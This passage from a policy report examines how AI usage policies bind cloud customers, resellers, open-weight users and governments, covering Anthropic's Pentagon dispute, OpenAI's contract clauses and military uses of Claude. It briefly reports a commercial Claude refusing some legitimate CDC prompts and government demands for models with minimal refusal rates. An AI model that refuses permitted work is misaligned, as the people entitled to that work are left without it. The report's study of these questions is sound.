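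The figure probably exaggerates the practical differences. Klyman matched wording so strictly that two policies could forbid the same thing in different words and still count as different. A provider enforcing the rules would care whether both policies forbid a scam, however they describe it.

Klyman saw two ways for a distributor to handle several developers' policies. It could enforce each policy separately, but there was little evidence that any distributor had done so, and it might lack the expertise. Or it could write one policy that combined the strictest rules of all its partners, which would forbid many uses that some partners allow.

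AWS has since taken a step towards the first option. Its service terms of May 2026 allow it to use automated tools to detect content that may violate its own policies or those of the developers whose models it sells, but don't commit it to enforcing every developer's list. The lists remain separate. AWS still publishes different agreements for Anthropic, Cohere and AI21. For Alibaba's Qwen models, which AWS sells itself, it refers customers to the licences published with the weights. It also has separate agreements for the same model, depending on whether a customer uses it through Bedrock's standard service or through Bedrock Marketplace.

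Davidson and colleagues found that developers' policies still differed widely in November 2025. They used a different method from Klyman's, so their finding can't show whether the agreement between Anthropic and the others has risen above 60%. To find out, someone would have to repeat Klyman's comparison on the current policies, ideally judging each rule by its meaning instead of its wording.

Rules on tracking people can differ widely within one cloud. AWS's rules for Rekognition, its own facial recognition service, allow police to keep a particular person under sustained surveillance with a court order or similar independent review, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A separate moratorium stops police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Anthropic's standard policy has no exception for court orders,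 so AWS would have to treat the same police request differently depending on which model received it.

### Authorised resellers and partners

US government agencies can buy Claude from Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the public sector. The agency pays Carahsoft but also enters an agreement with Anthropic, a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted to federal purchasing. That agreement contains the same clause on the usage policy as the terms for private customers, so an agency that bought Claude this way would have to follow Anthropic's ban on tracking unless it had a separate exception.

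The adapted terms also weaken Anthropic's position. Private customers have to follow any change to Anthropic's usage policy, but a change normally doesn't apply to a federal agency until its next order, unless it buys more services in the meantime. An agency that placed a one-year order in October 2026 could be free of the new conditions for machines until October 2027. If an agency considers a change material, it and Anthropic have to negotiate. Federal agencies also don't have to cover Anthropic's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the policy.

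Anthropic may end an agency's access immediately if the agency or any of its users breaks the terms, as far as the law allows. But the terms require Anthropic to keep providing the service while a formal dispute is pending, and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, a government official. If an agency disputed that it had broken the policy, Anthropic might have to keep supplying it until the dispute was over, a protection that private customers don't have.

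Less is publicly known about resale to private customers. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* covers firms that promote Claude or help others use it. These partners must follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can expel one immediately for a breach that creates a serious risk. It can also inspect a partner's records during the agreement and for a year afterwards. But membership does not give a firm the right to resell Claude, and Anthropic keeps terms for particular partner programmes in an online portal for members. The public therefore can't check which rules an authorised reseller must pass on to a private buyer.

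An integrator that sells to governments, as Palantir does to the US military, adds another contract between the developer and the agency. Unless one of these contracts is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency accepted the developer's ban.

### Unauthorised resale

Some people sell access to Claude without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid reselling its services without its express approval. Its usage policy bans customers from passing on access through unauthorised services, including ones that route other people's requests through a personal subscription. The policy also bans giving access to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

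These rules bind the seller, who is also responsible under the commercial terms for everything that happens on the account. The buyer may never have seen Anthropic's policy, and may live in a country where they could not become an ordinary customer. If the jealous husband's app ran on resold access, Anthropic would see only the seller's account, perhaps with thousands of strangers' requests mixed in. Banning the account would cut off the app and every other buyer, but only until the seller found another account.

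The trade should be treated as a separate channel, with *B* set near zero for the buyers, because the seller, who did accept the rules, broke them by making the sale. Anthropic's usage policy claims to cover "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, but counting all these buyers as bound on that basis would greatly overstate coverage.

Individual cases, such as the poxvirus grant application, show that the trade can matter, but not how large it is. Anthropic could give a better idea of its size by publishing how many accounts it bans for resale and how many requests passed through them. The number of requests would still be only a rough guide to the number of buyers, because one buyer might send a single question a day while another might run an automated business.

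Resale also makes incidents harder to attribute. A buyer must rely on the seller's claim about which model is answering, so a scammer who thinks he used Claude may have used a cheaper model. A researcher could then compare the scam with the wrong developer's policy.

### Licences for downloadable models

If the app company downloads a model, it accepts only the rules in the licence, and it may be unclear whether a court would enforce them. Developers usually write these rules into copyright licences, but Klyman pointed out that nobody is sure whether copyright protects a trained model. If it doesn't, someone who copies the weights may not need a licence, and so may not have to accept its conditions.

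Klyman also reported an argument that the restrictions would fail even without this problem. Developers let users modify their models and share the results, so the app company might get its model from someone who had adapted the original. The licences don't require that person to enforce the rules against the app company, and according to the argument, the original developer couldn't sue the company. The restrictions may also not apply to separate software that works with the model.

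Klyman still expected most businesses to comply with licences because of the legal risk, and most other users to have no interest in producing forbidden content. The doubts about licences matter most for people who intend to cause harm, who are also the hardest to find once they run the model on their own computers.

Meta bans military use of Llama, but in November 2024 it announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors working for them, could use the model. A contractor with cautious lawyers would probably have waited for that permission, which suggests that the ban had some effect. But the ban does little to stop a foreign army that has downloaded the weights and doesn't fear American courts.

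Usage rules for the same model weights can be more effective when a cloud provider hosts them. Microsoft's terms for Llama 3 and 4 on Azure forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and both Microsoft and Meta can enforce them. The terms contain no exception for US defence users, so a defence contractor would need separate permission to use Llama on Azure.

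Hosting can also add rules to a model that has almost none. DeepSeek's models on Azure carry the MIT licence, whose main condition is to keep the copyright notice. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, pointed out that this leaves customers with few restrictions on commercial use beyond Microsoft's own. The app company would have to obey Microsoft's code of conduct if it rented DeepSeek from Azure, but no usage policy would apply if it downloaded the same model and ran it on its own machines.

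### How much exposure lies in each channel

These contracts show whom the rules bind, but not how much harm comes through each channel. The differences between OpenAI's policy and Microsoft's hardly affect coverage if nearly all misuse happens in the developers' own apps. But if much of it goes through resold access and downloaded weights, closing the gaps in those channels would matter far more than adding another clause to Anthropic's policy.

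Anthropic and Cohere have some figures on customers' usage, so they could publish the share that goes through each cloud without reading anyone's requests. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google Cloud provided for notifications about how much each customer used Claude. Cohere's terms let it receive similar data from the marketplaces that sell its models, and AWS may share customers' usage information with developers if it leaves out the content.

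Revenue would be a poor substitute. People who use a free app bring in no subscription revenue but can still run scams. Companies may also count cloud sales differently. If customers spend $100 on a model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, one developer might report $100 of revenue and another $80. The number of requests or the amount of text that models process would be easier to compare.

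Even a full count of requests would not measure how much harm comes through each channel. Suppose that 60% of a model's requests come through the developer's own services and 40% through clouds, and that reviewers find 30 harmful uses per million direct requests and 60 per million cloud requests. The clouds would then account for 57% of the harmful uses. To get such rates, reviewers would have to examine random samples from both channels in the same way. Comparing the number of banned accounts would be misleading, because a developer that can read requests in only one channel will find more misuse there.

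No company has a full count of how much downloaded weights are used. A single download can serve one hobbyist or a product with millions of users. Cloud providers could report how much they run each open model. That would leave out only use on private machines, and surveys of businesses could cover some of it. Criminals and armies are unlikely to answer a survey, so their share could only be estimated roughly.

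Contract terms would be easier to disclose than usage figures because they wouldn't involve customers' data. Anthropic could publish the terms that authorised resellers must pass on, and OpenAI and Microsoft could publish any clause that requires Microsoft to apply OpenAI's prohibitions. These terms would show which customers the developers' rules bind, and usage figures would then show how much that matters.

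## What government contracts allow

Governments can negotiate much looser terms than other customers get. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the US military allowed offensive cyber operations, which its public policy forbids. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly depend on existing law. Some of the most important terms are still unknown because the public has seen only parts of each company's agreements.

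### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's public usage policy lets the company agree on different restrictions with certain government customers. Anthropic can tailor these restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that they and its safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. If that condition is met, the clause allows changes to any prohibition, even the ban on biological weapons. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish an exception or name the customer.

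The exceptions Anthropic described in 2024 were narrow. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to uncover human trafficking or to give early warning of military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at level 2 on its own AI risk scale.

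By January 2026 the exceptions were much wider. The companies whose platforms delivered Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a policy that allowed intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

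| Use | Public policy (November 2026) | Exceptions described in 2024 | Pentagon policy (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Banned if it tracks people without their consent | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Hacking | Banned without the system owner's permission | Malicious operations still banned | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Bans design, targeting and fire control | Design and use still banned | Bans lethal autonomous warfare |
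| Surveillance of Americans | Bans tracking even one person without consent | Public ban still applied | Bans mass surveillance |

The military's policy contained other restrictions, but Anthropic offered to drop most of them in the negotiations that followed. The two it refused to drop became its headline red lines.

Suppose an officer has Claude use phone records to work out where enemy commanders sleep, rank the commanders by importance and send the list to a pilot, who decides whether to bomb them. This breaks the public policy's bans on targeting and on tracking people without consent, and battlefield management is a listed example under the tracking ban. It crosses neither red line, because the commanders are foreign and a person decides whether to fire, so whether the officer may do it depends only on the exception.

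### How the dispute unfolded

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow any lawful use.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. His memo gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to add any-lawful-use wording to every contract for AI services. Hegseth also instructed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military use. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, highlighted this instruction in *Military AI Policy by Contract* and thought it could apply to a model's built-in refusals as well as to contract terms.

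Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued over wording for three months. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and saw no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law does permit domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

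*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, draws partly on private sources for its account of the last days of the talks. By then the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, and Anthropic had become willing to allow some use under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs intelligence wiretaps. They still disagreed over the Pentagon's insistence on using Claude to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans. If that is right, the red line on surveillance blocked something the Pentagon really wanted to do.

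Michael told Pirate Wires that it was "crazy" to portray the Pentagon as wanting mass surveillance. The same article reported that the Pentagon uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles. Michael could have been sincere if he did not consider analyzing purchased data to be surveillance.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael was still emailing Amodei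 about a contract, and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously tamper with a national security system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The judge also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand.

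The government had shown little sign of fearing sabotage. One of Hegseth's two threats implied that Anthropic was dangerous to national security, and the other that it was essential to it. The Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force, and officials later discussed using its new Mythos model. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not give it a right to sell Claude on its own terms. The court noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier.

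The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other case on September 25, ruling two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law, from 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law applies to what Anthropic does, even without a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The court answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't use the same version for ever.

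Both rulings can stand because the definitions differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about the government's motive. The California judge thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

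Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse lawful military requests, because that training also shapes what the model will do. A developer with a large government business now has more reason to hesitate before enforcing a red line, even one in its contract.

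On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect in the meantime.

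### OpenAI's clauses on weapons and automated decisions

OpenAI published several clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon on February 28. The first lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limits that follow are weaker than the red lines OpenAI announced on the same page.

One red line prohibits using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits using it to "independently direct" them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A model would cross the red line if it directed a swarm of drones that searched 20 kilometres of road for tanks and attacked any it found, with nobody approving the individual strikes.

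Using the model to direct the swarm might not breach the contract. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, and an official could argue that a commander exercised that judgment by choosing the road and the type of target. If no law or policy requires human control of each attack, the clause doesn't prohibit the swarm. An official could also argue that the model wasn't directing the swarm "independently" if an operator was watching on a screen. OpenAI's assurance that the swarm couldn't run its models depends on the cloud-only deployment, not on this clause.

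The contract also repeats the directive's requirement to test autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in realistic conditions before deploying them. Proper testing would address Amodei's worry about reliability but not his worry about oversight.

The clause on automated decisions has the same structure. OpenAI's red line covers "high-stakes automated decisions" in general, but the contract covers only those that existing rules reserve for a human. Suppose a model scores the employees of military contractors for trustworthiness, and software automatically cancels the base passes of the lowest-scoring 5%, some of whom lose their jobs as a result. The clause would allow this unless a law or policy required a person to approve each cancellation.

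### OpenAI's clauses on surveillance

The February text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Suppose the military buys location records for everyone who attended protests near its bases, deletes them after 90 days, and requires a colonel to approve each search. A government lawyer could argue that the time limit and the approvals constrain the monitoring, and that records anyone can buy are not private. Most people would still call it mass surveillance if the protests were large.

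Another clause bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally stops the military from enforcing the law at home, except where Congress has allowed it. One exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to suppress unrest. If a president invoked it during a riot, when people might need protection most, soldiers could probably use OpenAI's models to pick suspects out of video footage without breaching the clause.

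After protests from users and AI company employees, OpenAI announced additional contract wording on March 2. The first new sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to conduct domestic surveillance on "U.S. persons and nationals". Under the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of those people, including through buying or using commercial data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision.

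The word "intentionally" leaves a gap. An analyst looking for a foreign spy might have the model profile the owner of every phone that was in a certain hotel last month. If 400 of the 500 owners are Americans, their profiles are by-products of the search for one foreigner. Tillipman warned that "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products or has procedures for handling them. A law firm consulted by Jeremy Howard, an AI entrepreneur, was surprised that the ban didn't extend at least to recklessness.

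The term "U.S. persons" leaves another gap. In intelligence law, it covers citizens and permanent residents but not tourists or students on temporary visas, even inside the country. The same hotel search could therefore target a French student in Boston without violating the new wording.

### Brad Carson's narrow reading

The sentence on purchased data is the most valuable addition because it addresses Amodei's main example of surveillance the law permits. Brad Carson, a former congressman and former Army general counsel, thought the sentence would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. He then imagined how an "evil" general counsel might get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduced.

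The lawyer would begin with "surveillance". The contract cites FISA, whose technical definition of the term centres on intercepting communications, so analysing legally sold location records would not count. "Tracking" would mean following a particular person over time, and "monitoring" would also have to continue over time. A single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York intercepts no communications, follows no particular person and does not continue over time, so on this reading the contract allows it.

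The argument about surveillance is the weakest part. The clause expressly includes the use of purchased data, and courts usually avoid readings that leave words in a contract without effect. But the words about purchased data would have an effect even on the narrow reading, because the clause would still prohibit the Pentagon from using such data to follow one named American for six months. A court would therefore not need to extend those words to the mosque search to give them effect.

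Carson also noticed that the sentence begins with what "the Department understands" instead of prohibiting the conduct. His imaginary lawyer would argue that this is weaker than a prohibition. Carson was pointing out that the wording allowed this argument, not predicting that the Pentagon would make it.

The two readings can give very different estimates of coverage. If one-off searches caused 60% of the harm from the military's use of purchased data on Americans, the clause would cover 100% of the harm on the ordinary reading and at most 40% on the narrow one. An analyst with only the published text would have to report that whole range.

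### Whether the contract freezes the law

Several of these limits depend on laws and policies that the government can change. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow today's standards even if it later relaxed them.

The published clauses give little support for a freeze. The only rule they cite by full date is the directive on autonomous weapons, dated January 25, 2023, and that date appears in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation or policy. The surveillance clauses mention "applicable" directives and laws, which could easily mean whichever ones apply at the time. Thezvi reported that almost all the legal opinions disagreed with OpenAI, though the case for a freeze was stronger for the weapons directive. An unpublished part of the contract may contain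 clearer wording.

A freeze would help if the Pentagon's new directive on autonomy, which the White House ordered in June, is looser than the old one. It would not restrict uses that were already lawful in February 2026. According to Carson, the mosque search was lawful then, so the government could still run it under a freeze unless the March addition prohibits it.

### Who decides what the words mean

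In practice the government interprets the contract first, because its officials decide how to use the model. Tillipman argued that the main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches was who would interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

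If OpenAI discovered the mosque search and considered it a breach, it could complain or end the contract, but the search would already be over. A supplier under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working during a dispute, and if it wins, it usually gets money.

Many of the military's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing rules. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was one. The two sides can set their own procedure for disputes, so a developer could negotiate a right to suspend the service immediately, or end up with almost no remedy. OpenAI hasn't revealed which type of contract it signed. The type of contract also matters outside the military. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes several ways the government buys AI, each of which divides rights differently. The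 most common is to buy a model as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms.

OpenAI would be in a much stronger position if its safety stack could block the mosque search. The company says it keeps full discretion over the safety stack, but the published clauses don't settle what happens when the stack blocks a lawful use. Tillipman asked which provision would then prevail. If OpenAI's discretion prevails, the company can stop the search without first winning an argument about what "monitoring" means. If "all lawful purposes" prevails, blocking the search could breach the contract. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would prefer the second outcome.

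### The files released in September

More of the contracts became public in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the July 2025 deals and later amendments.

Besides selling software, all four companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, take part in simulated crises with its staff, forecast risks and help refine models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The companies were therefore working in the same fields as their red lines, so a dispute about wording was always likely. But "autonomous systems" also covers unarmed machines, such as a drone that carries supplies, so the phrase does not show that Anthropic agreed to power autonomous weapons.

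The only classified-network agreement in the files is OpenAI's, dated February 27. It provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", which can include combatant commands. The government completely redacted a section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the files on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so this doesn't show that OpenAI obtained more oversight than those companies.

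The most disputed phrase appears in another OpenAI document, an amendment numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that the document was a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

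The Pentagon's handling of the document makes this hard to verify. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. This fits OpenAI's account if the parties had removed the phrase before signing.

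There is some reason to believe OpenAI's denial, because it is specific and the release of the correct document could easily disprove it. But it covers only the phrase, not other ways of asking for the same thing. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", and the government redacted all of its text.

Even if the phrase "minimal refusal rates" had survived, its effect would have depended on which refusals OpenAI removed. It could describe a model that helps to plan air strikes or one that helps epidemiologists study a virus. Khlaaf thought it probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. But an agency can also have harmless reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts.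 Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the California court.

### Similar terms for other suppliers and agencies

After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Google and xAI for its classified networks. Hegseth's memo requires any-lawful-use wording in all such contracts. If OpenAI's safety stack blocked the mosque search, an analyst might therefore be able to run it on another supplier's model. Altman expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

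Civilian agencies may get similar terms. By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had drafted a clause requiring suppliers to allow their AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. Tillipman reported that it would also forbid AI systems to refuse analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". For example, Anthropic's public policy requires a qualified person to review each decision by Claude to reject a benefit application. Under the draft clause, Anthropic probably couldn't insist on that review if a welfare office wanted to automate rejections, unless the law required it. The clause would therefore apply well beyond the subjects of the red lines, including to the high-risk uses that affect ordinary people most often.

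Israel reportedly obtained a different kind of concession from Google and Amazon, which in 2021 won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms and acceptable use policy.

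Both accounts could be true if the rules bind the Israeli government but Google cannot impose the usual penalty for breaking them. In the coverage formula, *B* would then be high and *S* could be close to zero. Nimbus covers cloud services in general, not only AI models, but a government that wanted to use a model without interference from its developer could ask for the same term.

Congress could change what all the American contracts allow without renegotiating any of them. If it used an annual defence bill, such as the one for 2027, to ban the military from analysing purchased data on Americans without a warrant, the mosque search would no longer be a lawful use. Every any-lawful-use contract would then exclude it, whichever company supplied the model, whereas a developer's red line restricts only the use of that developer's models.

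### The terms that would settle the matter

For surveillance, the most useful term would be a definition of "domestic surveillance" in OpenAI's contract, if there is one. It would need to specify whether that includes one-off searches of purchased data and profiles of Americans produced as by-products of a search for someone else. The signed version of the March additions would show whether they took effect as OpenAI announced them.

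For weapons, the limits depend on which rules "require human control" and whether a commander's choice of an area and a type of target counts as that control. The contract's wording would also confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that it freezes the applicable law, depending on whether it fixes the relevant directive by date. The redacted section on "Mission Models" would show which refusals, if any, OpenAI agreed to reduce.

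The redacted "System Oversight" section may matter more than any of these. If it lets OpenAI make the final decision on what its safety stack blocks, the vague wording elsewhere matters less, because OpenAI can act on its own interpretation. If it gives the Pentagon a right to override a block, the vague wording becomes the main protection. The dispute clause would show whether OpenAI may suspend the service during a dispute.

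Anthropic would need to publish the usage policy it wrote for the Pentagon. Comparing it line by line with the public policy would show how many of the 88 prohibitions still applied to the military in January 2026, and Anthropic's last offer would show how many it was prepared to give up. The agreements with Google and xAI would also need to be published and compared with those companies' public policies.

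Some of the unpublished contract text may describe real military plans, which the government has good reason to withhold, but a definition of surveillance or a procedure for disputes reveals nothing about an operation. OpenAI has already published several clauses word for word, including those on weapons and intelligence, so it and the Pentagon could also publish the definitions that go with them.

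## What governments have used the models for

Reporters and officials have documented no government use that clearly crossed a headline red line. Several of the documented uses would break the developers' public policies, which forbid ordinary customers to use the models to choose military targets or track people. The evidence often shows that a model was part of a larger system but not what it did there, and sometimes not which model it was.

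### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026 US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), two people with knowledge of the operation said the military used Claude during the raid, not just to prepare for it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude reached the military through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, and Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role or Palantir's.

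The military had used Claude before to analyse satellite images and intelligence. If it did the same in Caracas, Claude might have compared pictures of a compound to work out where the guards had moved. That would cross neither red line, because the surveillance was abroad and soldiers decided when to shoot. Anthropic's public policy was stricter and, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, forbade customers to facilitate violence or carry out certain kinds of surveillance. But the military had its own policy, which allowed intelligence analysis, so the Pentagon could probably use Claude in ways that private customers could not.

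A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude. It said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Its confidence therefore probably rested on assurances and on how much the policy allowed, not on records of the raid.

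Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died. Nobody can say how many of those deaths, if any, count as exposure, because what Claude contributed is unknown.

### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military kept using Claude while waiting for a replacement, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning strikes.

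In a talk reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combines radar signals, drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield. He said it then suggests which unit should strike a target and with which munitions, and the commander chooses by clicking on a screen. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war.

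Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), listed its uses as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Klare wrote that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) likewise described Claude as an add-on that links Maven's other models and makes them easier to use. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate large language models.

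These accounts may be compatible. Suppose an officer asks for the ten most important radar stations near a planned flight path. Claude could turn the request into a database search, an older model could score the results, and Maven could display the ranking. Someone might call that target identification, even though it would be true that Claude didn't draw up the list.

Even an interface can increase exposure by making the process faster. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). If 100 people (an invented number) each spent 12 hours a day checking targets, they would have 72 minutes per target at the old rate and about 14 at the new one. The military struck fewer targets than that maximum, hitting about 1,000 in the first 24 hours and averaging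 roughly 340 a day over the 38 days.

Defense One noted that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, and no public account describes Maven launching an attack by itself. Anthropic's red line against fully autonomous weapons therefore doesn't cover this use, but its public usage policy does because it forbids targeting and battlefield management. The public can't check whether the Pentagon's version of that policy allowed target selection, though Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's military tasks without objecting to it.

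### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood on land that once belonged to a military base, and US records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the change years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected.

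At first, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on a school in Iran. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated data. A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to the targeting system Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, Maven included the school among its recommended targets, some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

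Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article on the same investigation. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later gave Maven a function that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies.

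Nobody has shown that Claude helped put the school on the list. The outdated record could also have misled planners who had no AI. Lawfare compared the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. How much Maven contributed depends on whether staff with more time would have compared old and new satellite pictures. They might not have, since the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Palantir's new function suggests that software could have helped prevent the strike if someone had set it to check the records.

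The case supports the critics' claim that a red line against full autonomy leaves out serious harm. A person could approve the strike without crossing that line and still kill 123 children. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, attributes such errors to automation bias, which can occur while people are formally in charge.

### Immigration enforcement and policing

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 238 uses for 2025, including 86 in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported 51, nearly twice as many as the year before.

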